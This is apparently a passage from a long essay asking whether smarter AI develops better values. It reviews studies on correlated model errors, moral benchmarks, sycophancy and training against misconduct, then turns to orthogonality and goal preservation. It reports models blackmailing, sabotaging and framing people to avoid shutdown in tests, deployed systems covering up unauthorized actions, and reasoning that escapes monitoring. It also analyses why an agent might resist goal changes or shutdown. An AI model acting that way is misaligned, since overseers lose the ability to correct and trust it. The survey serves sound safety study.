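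Graders may also penalize a successor for being right where they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

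The ladder is meant to avoid this problem by having graders judge the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. But Bentham's Bulldog lets graders treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence that the reasoning went wrong. In 1820, a philosopher who shared James Mill's views might have dismissed an AI's argument for women's suffrage on those grounds.

### When agreement is evidence

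Both schemes could use agreement as a check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs in different ways and trusting them on the questions where they agree. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they tended to make the same mistakes.

Suppose ten judges each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and all ten say yes. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

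Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Let each judge's error have variance σ², and let any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but ρ remains. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges leave 55% of a single judge's variance and a thousand leave 50.05%. An unlimited number would leave 50%, the same as two independent judges.

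| Error correlation (ρ) | Variance left with 10 judges | Variance left with 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 28% | About 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | About 50% |
| 0.8 | 82% | About 80% |

Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may be far from independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that other research found among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

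The figure of 0.77 overstates how similarly the models reasoned. When an event with a 50% chance happens, every forecaster who said about 50% was too low, however they reached that number. If every question were like this and the forecasters' own mistakes were independent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. But chance probably does not explain all of Spiro's result. The Metaculus community's forecasts on the same questions had a Brier score of 0.084, about half the models' score, so much of the models' error was avoidable. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

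Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four answers per question, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten answers per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Whether the two models came from the same company made little difference on either leaderboard. More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

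This last finding is a problem for Shulman's scheme, because agreement may be least informative among the AIs that do best on checkable questions. The finding may only reflect which questions strong models miss. There are few of them, and they may have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the official key. But hard moral questions may also have tempting wrong answers.

Majority voting can even lose correct answers that some models found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The researchers could identify the best model because they had an answer key. On moral questions, a ruler would see the same kind of disagreement but have no answer key to show which model to follow.

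Agreement between AIs would be more convincing if they had learned from different sources, especially if they also began with opposed views. This is hard to arrange because almost all writing about ethics comes from humans, and every AI might inherit the same mistakes from it.

### Whether philosophers judge more consistently

Professional philosophers offer a partial test of the transfer argument among people. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research that found philosophers do better than others on a set of simple mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong. If skill in reasoning carries over to ethics, irrelevant details should affect philosophers’ moral judgements less than other people’s.

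Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person flips a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping someone there through a trapdoor.

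Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, presumably because some people who had just condemned pushing felt they should condemn the switch too. The share who rated the two cases the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when it came second. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for the other academics. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

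Wording also affected the participants' choices. They chose between a option certain to save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none of them. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half the participants were told to reflect and consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long to answer, but the instructions reduced neither effect.

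A 2012 study by the same researchers also found that philosophers were no less prone to order effects than other people. The order of the cases seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. When the switch case came first, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% when it came second. The 2015 study did not replicate this result, so the effect on principles is less certain than the effect on judgments about cases.

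Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a slightly more favourable result from a preregistered study that tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The effects were smaller for philosophers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one case, whether an action was described as saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman influenced only the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that even this effect would not be significant after correcting for the testing of several scenarios.

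These studies are good evidence that people can become better at reasoning without making more consistent moral judgements. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could judge each pair of cases in both orders and average the results. That would remove the effect of order, though the average could still be wrong. Philosophers also rarely get the feedback that improves forecasters, because nobody can show them which of their answers were wrong.

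Professional philosophers remain divided over moral theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 32% of them accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges actions partly by duties and rights. About 31% favoured consequentialism, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. If exactly one of these theories is correct, most philosophers have not found it. They may still agree on most everyday questions, since a deontologist and a consequentialist can both condemn a robbery. But the theories disagree on questions like how many people should exist, and training in philosophy has not produced a consensus on these for a superintelligence to extend.

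### Whether intelligence protects people from bias

Intelligent people might be able to correct their moral views if they could see their own biases. However, in a 2012 study by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich, people with greater cognitive ability were more likely to show the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. They were generally no less biased when tested.

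Later research has made the link with ability look doubtful. Mandel, Collins and colleagues note in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) that a 2015 study found no link with verbal test scores and a slight link in the opposite direction with mathematical ones. Their own two experiments, with 1,057 participants, confirmed that people rate themselves as less biased than others. In the first, participants rated other people's bias at an average of 4.7 out of 7 and their own at 4.2. But part of this gap may come from the way researchers ask the question, because the instructions describe a bias as something people commonly show and give participants no information about their own bias.

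A more troubling possibility is that intelligence helps people defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients without the cream got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream seems to work if one compares just the numbers who improved, 223 and 107. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the cream's users did worse.

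In another version, the same figures described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer suited their politics. The gap was 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and 25 among those who were not. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the more numerate participants had used their skill to check the figures only when the obvious reading went against their side.

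Other researchers have mostly failed to find this difference. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* reports that people favoured their own side, but more numerate people did so no more than others. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version of the experiment, about immigration, with 746 people in Western Europe. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among four studies from 2020 to 2022 that did not find the effect. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected to calling such a study a failed replication, because its sample and design differed from his. But a 2023 study that took account of concerns about the earlier replications did not find the effect either.

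Intelligence therefore often fails to make people less biased, at least when they have a stake in the answer, though it would be a mistake to claim that it generally makes them more biased. A superintelligence might have no political side to protect, but its training could still incline it to defend certain conclusions.

### Intelligence and wider moral concern

The best human evidence that skill with facts carries over to values comes from studies of whom people care about. In a 2008 study of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale found that those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more likely at 30 to oppose racism and support working women. Education explained only part of the link. In a 2007 study of the same generation, a score one standard deviation higher at age 10 was associated with 38% higher odds of being vegetarian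 at 30, or 20% after the researchers accounted for sex, social class and qualifications.

If wider concern for others is a moral improvement, these results suggest that r is above zero. But intelligent children may also be quicker to learn the opinions that educated adults around them approve of. That would have made them more liberal in 1970s Britain, but it might have made them better at defending slavery in a society whose educated class defended it. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford found in 2016 that Americans with greater cognitive ability were less prejudiced against some groups but more prejudiced against others, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. The apparently wider concern may therefore partly be concern for different people.

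Comparing ethicists with other professors is useful because both groups are highly educated. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. Nine per cent of the ethicists thought that the typical professor had no duty to give to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups.

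Education in general cannot explain these large differences. Studying ethics may have led people to extend their concern to animals and strangers. Or people who already cared about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists, or many ethicists may have read the same few persuasive authors. In that last case, their agreement would be weaker evidence, as it is among AIs with similar training.

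Their conduct differed much less than their opinions. At their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust also combined 17 measures of behaviour, including whether philosophers answered students' emails, paid their conference fees and took their rubbish with them. Ethicists behaved badly in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and China likewise found few differences in behaviour. These figures are weak evidence of whether ethicists know more about right and wrong, since someone can correctly judge that eating meat is bad and still eat it.

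## What tests of AI models show

Researchers can test AI models more thoroughly than they can test ethicists, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times in different wordings. They can also compare models of very different sizes to see whether moral judgement improves as capability grows.

The tests measure how closely a model agrees with people, how consistent its choices are, whether it keeps to an answer under pressure, and how well it explains itself. None of them directly measures whether the model's moral views are correct. A model could share a mistake with most people, repeat it consistently, refuse to give it up and defend it well. The tests can still rule models out, since a model that contradicted itself or gave in to anyone who disagreed would be a poor judge of values on almost any view of ethics.

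### Agreement with people

In the Moral Machine experiment, people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put similar dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, some of which differed only in whether extended reasoning was on. The largest model had about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), nearly 4,000 times as many as the smallest.

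Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios, which varied nine factors such as the characters' age, their social status and how many of them there were. Takemoto estimated how strongly each factor affected a model's choices and compared the results with the same nine estimates for people. If mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model and hᵢ is its effect on people, the distance between them is

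D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models were closer to people, with the distance falling roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance requires a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50, on logarithmic scales).

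Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, particularly if they were small. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% in a model with a billion parameters, but made no difference in one with about 550 billion. A model's release date had no detectable effect once its size was accounted for, although nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025. The sizes of the proprietary models are third-party estimates, because the companies do not publish them.

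If correct values are whatever people now favour, as some simple subjectivists think, these results show a slow improvement. They cannot show that any model judges better than people do, because a model would get the best possible score, a distance of zero, by copying average human opinion, including its mistakes.

The distance also doesn't show in which direction a model differs from people. Suppose people are 30 percentage points more likely to spare a character of high status than one of low status. A model that ignores status and a model that favours high status by 60 points are equally far from people on this factor. Many readers would think the first model's judgments were better than people's and the second's were worse.

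Even a model that perfectly matched present opinion might be a poor guide in new circumstances. People may prefer to spare the young because the young have more years left. In a society without ageing, someone aged 300 could expect as many more years of life as someone aged 30, but a ruler that only copied the preference would keep favouring the young after the reason had disappeared. The participants were also mostly from Western countries, and Takemoto says their average opinion is not a universal moral standard.

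A test could detect better judgement than most people have only if its answer key were more accurate than prevailing opinion. Researchers could use questions on which opinion has changed. For example, they could train models of several sizes only on writing from before 1800 and see whether the larger ones were more critical of slavery. They would still have to assume that present opinion is an improvement. Abolitionists were also already publishing by then, so a larger model might just have learned their arguments more thoroughly.

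### Resistance to pressure

A good judge of values should change its mind when it hears a good argument, but not just because someone disagrees. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models meet this standard, using 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones. Each question had two possible answers. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark whose makers labelled one answer to each as correct.

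The models answered each question on its own and again with a note saying, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. The favoured answer was sometimes the labelled one and sometimes a different one. Varying the instructions and the strength of the note brought the total to 972,000 responses.

| Measure (average of nine models) | Factual questions | Moral questions |
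|---|---|---|
| First answers that matched the label | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers given up after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Correlation between capability and giving in to misleading notes | −0.78 | +0.03 |

Kim and Flanigan measured capability by accuracy on the factual questions. More capable models were better at resisting misleading notes about facts, but not about morals. On moral questions, the models followed helpful and misleading notes equally often. Kim and Flanigan call this "direction-blind" and think making models larger is unlikely to fix it. If they are right, this is strong evidence that skill with facts does not carry over to values.

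The problem is that the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, it must respond about equally to both kinds of note. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and 500 answers match the labels by chance. A note favouring the other answer counts as misleading for those 500 and helpful for the rest. Because the two groups of questions differ only by chance, a model that switches 37% of the time in one will switch about 37% of the time in the other.

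However, at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer to about two-thirds of the moral questions. Random guessing would produce that much agreement on only 18% of questions, so the models were not guessing. Yet their answers to the questions they agreed on matched the labels only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for factual questions with the same level of agreement. The team may have put some labels on the wrong answers when it converted the questions to a two-choice format. Or the models may have shared a habit, such as favouring option A, which was correct half the time. Either explanation would leave open whether capable models can tell good moral advice from bad.

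The correlation of +0.03 is less affected by this problem, because a model can give in to a note whether or not the label is right. But it is still weak evidence, because all nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and the result depends heavily on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. That model rarely changed its moral answers and did little better than chance on factual questions. Without it, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.45, which would suggest that more capable models resist moral pressure somewhat better, though eight models are too few to establish a trend.

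Reasoning before answering often made the models easier to sway. Misleading notes swayed GPT-4o 13.1% of the time when it answered moral questions directly and 34.1% of the time when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning. When its reasoning had no length limit, misleading notes that cited experts swayed it 56% of the time, compared with about 10% when it answered directly. These notes did not name the experts or explain their views, though it may be reasonable to give some weight to expert opinion. Reasoning first also made most of the models easier to sway on factual questions, so this weakness is not specific to ethics.

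Models that interpret images can be even less stable. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 23 such models pictures with descriptions and asked whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then tried to change each answer without changing what happened in the scene, for example by adding a misleading justification, putting a green tick on the picture, or having a user disagree up to five times. On average, the models changed 40.3% of their answers.

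That average depends on the choice of methods. Ticks and crosses changed only about 12% of the answers, while the most effective method, writing the opening words of the model's reply, changed more than 60%. Answers produced this way may reflect how the model completes text rather than a judgment about the scene.

The effect of size varied between model families. The table gives the share of answers that changed when a user kept disagreeing, averaged over three areas of morality.

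| Family | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97% (7 billion parameters) | 17% (34 billion) |
| InternVL3 | 51% (2 billion) | 14% (38 billion) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72% (3 billion) | 88% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 78% (4 billion) | 90% (27 billion) |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the families in which larger models gave in more often, but the other two families improved with size by much more than these worsened. Size alone therefore does not determine how stable a model is, and differences in training may matter more.

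A model could get a perfect score on this test by never changing its mind. If a model in the 1820s had shared James Mill's views on women's suffrage, it should have kept them when people merely repeated that he was wrong, but changed them when William Thompson explained why. To test for this, researchers would need to compare how a model responds to good and bad arguments, and people would first have to agree on which arguments are good.

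### Whether choices become more coherent

Pressure tests examine one answer at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome they preferred. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

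Choices are inconsistent if they form a cycle, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Their preferences also affected their behaviour to some extent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

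More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models had learned from overlapping data. Getting closer to the truth about values would also make models more alike, but they can share moral mistakes just as they share factual ones. *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026), from the automated website The Stochastic Parrot, adds a small amount of newer evidence of agreement. It reports that 22 models gave near-unanimous answers to some of its twelve moral questions, but their less decided answers often changed when the site repeated the question.

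The particular values that Mazeika and colleagues found make it harder to believe that the models were converging on the truth. The team estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They did this by fitting a curve to its choices for each country, with the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and U is how much the model values them. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, the model values ten lives in the first country as much as one in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks such a model directly, it may deny valuing people in one country more than people in another.

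These figures may not reflect only how much the model valued the lives. The researchers described the outcomes as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so some choices may reflect what it inferred from an observation. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a model can have coherent preferences that nearly everyone would reject, including ones under which it would be consistent to sacrifice ten people to save one.

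Other values also changed with scale. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, which is reassuring only if those values are good.

The models' attitudes to time raise a further doubt about whether greater intelligence reduces error about values. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. Larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better. People discount in a similar way, which can lead them to reverse their decisions as time passes. Someone might prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but prefer $1,100 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60. After five years, they would face the first choice again and change their mind without having learned anything new. Many economists regard this as an error.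 If they are right, larger models reproduced a human error more closely while becoming more coherent in other ways.

### Moral explanations

A model's reasons might reveal more than its choices. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through following society's rules (stage 4) to applying universal principles (stage 6). In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these stages to classify more than 600 answers from 13 models to six moral dilemmas.

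Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Model size explained only about 5% of the variation in stage, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average stage of 5.17. Some medium-sized models gave reasons typical of a higher stage than their choices. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning as such people do.

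That interpretation is plausible for models whose reasons do not fit their choices. The high scores are weaker evidence for it because, as the team acknowledges, the top stages describe much the same language that developers reward in training. A model could score well by using that language whether or not its reasoning was sound. The other AI models that assigned the stages may also have learned to favour it. The small models already scored above 5 out of 6, so the scale left little room for larger ones to do better.

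Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at about the same stage across all six dilemmas, and they treat this as a sign that the models were not reasoning about the details. But a person who carefully applied universal principles to them would also stay at one stage while reaching different conclusions.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A good moral explanation from either newer model would be weaker evidence of how it reached its decision. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

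### What training changes

Developers can train models to behave better rather than wait for good values to emerge with size, but it is harder to make that behaviour carry over to situations the training did not include. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour by measuring how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such scenarios.

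| Added training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Showing the model what to do helped much less than also showing it why. The examples of advice were the most efficient, at about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 85 million in the larger set of dilemmas. They also differed more from the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step,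 the rate of misconduct was 19%.

Training models on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve their behaviour in separate automated audits, but training them on advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later training.

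These results support one part of the optimistic view because they show that a model can learn a principle in one setting and apply it in a very different one. But most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not know how well the methods will work on more capable models, and they cannot rule out serious misconduct in untested situations.

More recent experience at the same company is less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These systems are far more capable than the models in most of the tests above, so greater skill with facts has not been enough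 to make their conduct reliable. But a system could know that a cover-up is wrong and attempt it anyway, so these failures do not show that the systems are poor judges of right and wrong.

Even when training carries over, what a model learns depends on the training material. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. In both this experiment and the work on Claude's constitution, people chose the values, and researchers tested whether the models learned them. If a document contained a mistaken view about how many people should be born, training that generalized well would lead the model to apply that mistake to more decisions.

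## Whether an agent that learned better values would adopt them

Even if the ruler's builders did give it a mistaken view about births, and it discovered the mistake after long study, it might still keep its old policy. A system can fail to do good because it does not know what is good, or because it knows but is not motivated to act on that knowledge. Greater intelligence might correct only the first failure. The ethicists who condemned eating meat but ate it anyway are a mild human example of the second. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses a more extreme example, the amoralist, who could write excellent ethics papers but feels no motivation to act on them. Carlsmith draws a closely related distinction between being able to reason as people would want and being disposed to do so.

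### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and instrumental goals as means to it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

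This is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people often confuse it with two stronger claims:

- There is a substantial chance that superintelligent systems will have goals that are bad for people.
- Knowing how intelligent a system is gives almost no information about its goals.

The essay argues that showing that a combination is possible tells us very little about how likely it is. Someone could build a car with square wheels, but that is no reason to expect one on the road. Nearly all developers want their systems to be safe, so if safe goals are about as easy to build in as any others, most capable systems will have them. A system may also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility.

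The possibility claim is hard to deny. Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, which would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on this. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or an intelligent system might never form them. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Parfit thought it would be irrational for a man to care about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still be superb at planning. People who believe that every fully rational agent is moral can therefore accept the thesis if they think a superintelligence might not be fully rational.

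### Why an agent might refuse better goals

The practical question is what a system with a bad goal would do when it learned of a better one. Suppose the ruler's only final goal is to maximize years of healthy life, and it considers adopting a goal that also gives weight to how many people get to live. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that an agent in this position has not changed its goal yet. It will therefore ask which choice better serves the goal it has now. With some made-up scores, the comparison might look like this:

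| Choice | Score on the present goal | Score on the proposed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 100 | 40 |
| Adopt the proposed goal | 60 | 90 |

An agent that judges a proposed change to its goal only by its current goal will generally refuse the change. It could fully understand why other people think the proposed goal is better and still refuse. Bostrom expects agents with almost any final goal to protect it in this way, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it.

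An agent may still have reason to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and meets a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The second AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first adopts its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips. In both examples the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its old one, and it would accept a worse goal for the same reason.

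In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute whether rationality requires agents to protect their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the critic says, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but doesn't take a step she needs to get one.

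Who is right depends on how an agent values the future. Let V₀ be its present values, Vₜ its values at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world then. The agent could try to maximize either of these totals:

- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximizes the first total judges the whole future by its present values, so it resists changing them. An agent that maximizes the second would be willing to change its values, but another participant in the discussion notes that it would choose whichever ones were easiest to satisfy. Neither agent has a particular reason to choose better values. One of the paper's authors grants in the discussion that people may well build AIs of the first kind, and says the paper denies only that instrumental rationality alone would make an AI preserve its goals.

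A system could also treat people well without caring about them. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour: kindness might pay, the system might have a lasting kind disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is enough, or likely, unless someone designs the system for it. Kindness pays when others can monitor, reward and punish an agent. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's worry that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. According to a summary on LessWrong, people could rely on such incentives only while their power roughly matched the machine's. The summary adds that a powerful system is unlikely to start valuing benevolence for its own sake, because changing its goals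 would usually make it less likely to achieve its existing ones.

### Whether general intelligence includes questioning goals

Fox and Shulman modelled intelligence as the ability to maximize a reward that someone else has fixed. Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that such a model leaves no room for an agent to revise its goals. They accept that an agent can be skilled at pursuing goals whatever its goals are. But they argue that a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people in virtually every field, and people can reflect on their goals and change them.

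Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent system for playing the board game Go. Those who fear such a system expect it to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason about so much outside the game would never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the system could consider that thought, but whether it would accept it depends on what "matter more" means. If it means "lead to more wins", the claim is false, and a more intelligent system would be better at rejecting it. If it refers to some other standard, such as reducing suffering, the system could agree that killing everyone is worse by that standard and carry on because it does not care about the standard. Dung likewise argues that a superintelligence might give better answers than anyone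 else about what it ought to do, yet not want to do it. Both accept that such a system could reflect on its goals but deny that reflection would give it a motive to change them.

Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and say that anyone who thinks an agent could have moral insight without motivation must defend that view, since people do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. Dung's first explanation is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This is unconvincing, because people go on hunger strike for causes they believe in. His second, better explanation is that people may differ from AI systems, which get their goals and skills separately. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can train very capable systems on almost any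 reward. Some systems that play video games, for example, go round in circles for ever because it scores points.

Dung leaves open whether developers could train a generally intelligent system on any reward they chose. Peter Railton has argued that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other, citing evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, it would be hard for a system without moral sensitivity to become generally intelligent. Dung replies that a system could have moral ability without being motivated to act morally. But if responding properly to someone's pain includes wanting to relieve it, this reply assumes the point in dispute, which only experience with more general systems could settle.

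### Whether working out a goal leads to ethics

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) challenges the assumption that an agent has a definite goal to protect. Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody can use it because the machine has turned all the people and paper into clips. Builders cannot answer every such question in advance, so the system would have to work out what its goal means.

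This looks impossible at first. If the system revises its goal to meet some deeper standard, the deeper standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen's way out is coherence. The system can look for the reading that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, much as people do when they try to work out what would make them happy. He then argues that the search for coherence leads to ethics:

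1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. A woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might book an operation for a Tuesday without anaesthetic to save money. She would then have to hire thugs to drag her there, because she will care once Tuesday comes.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
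3. Just as the AI expects its successors to serve its goals, it will see itself as a successor of its designers and read its own goal in the light of theirs. It will therefore make useful paperclips.
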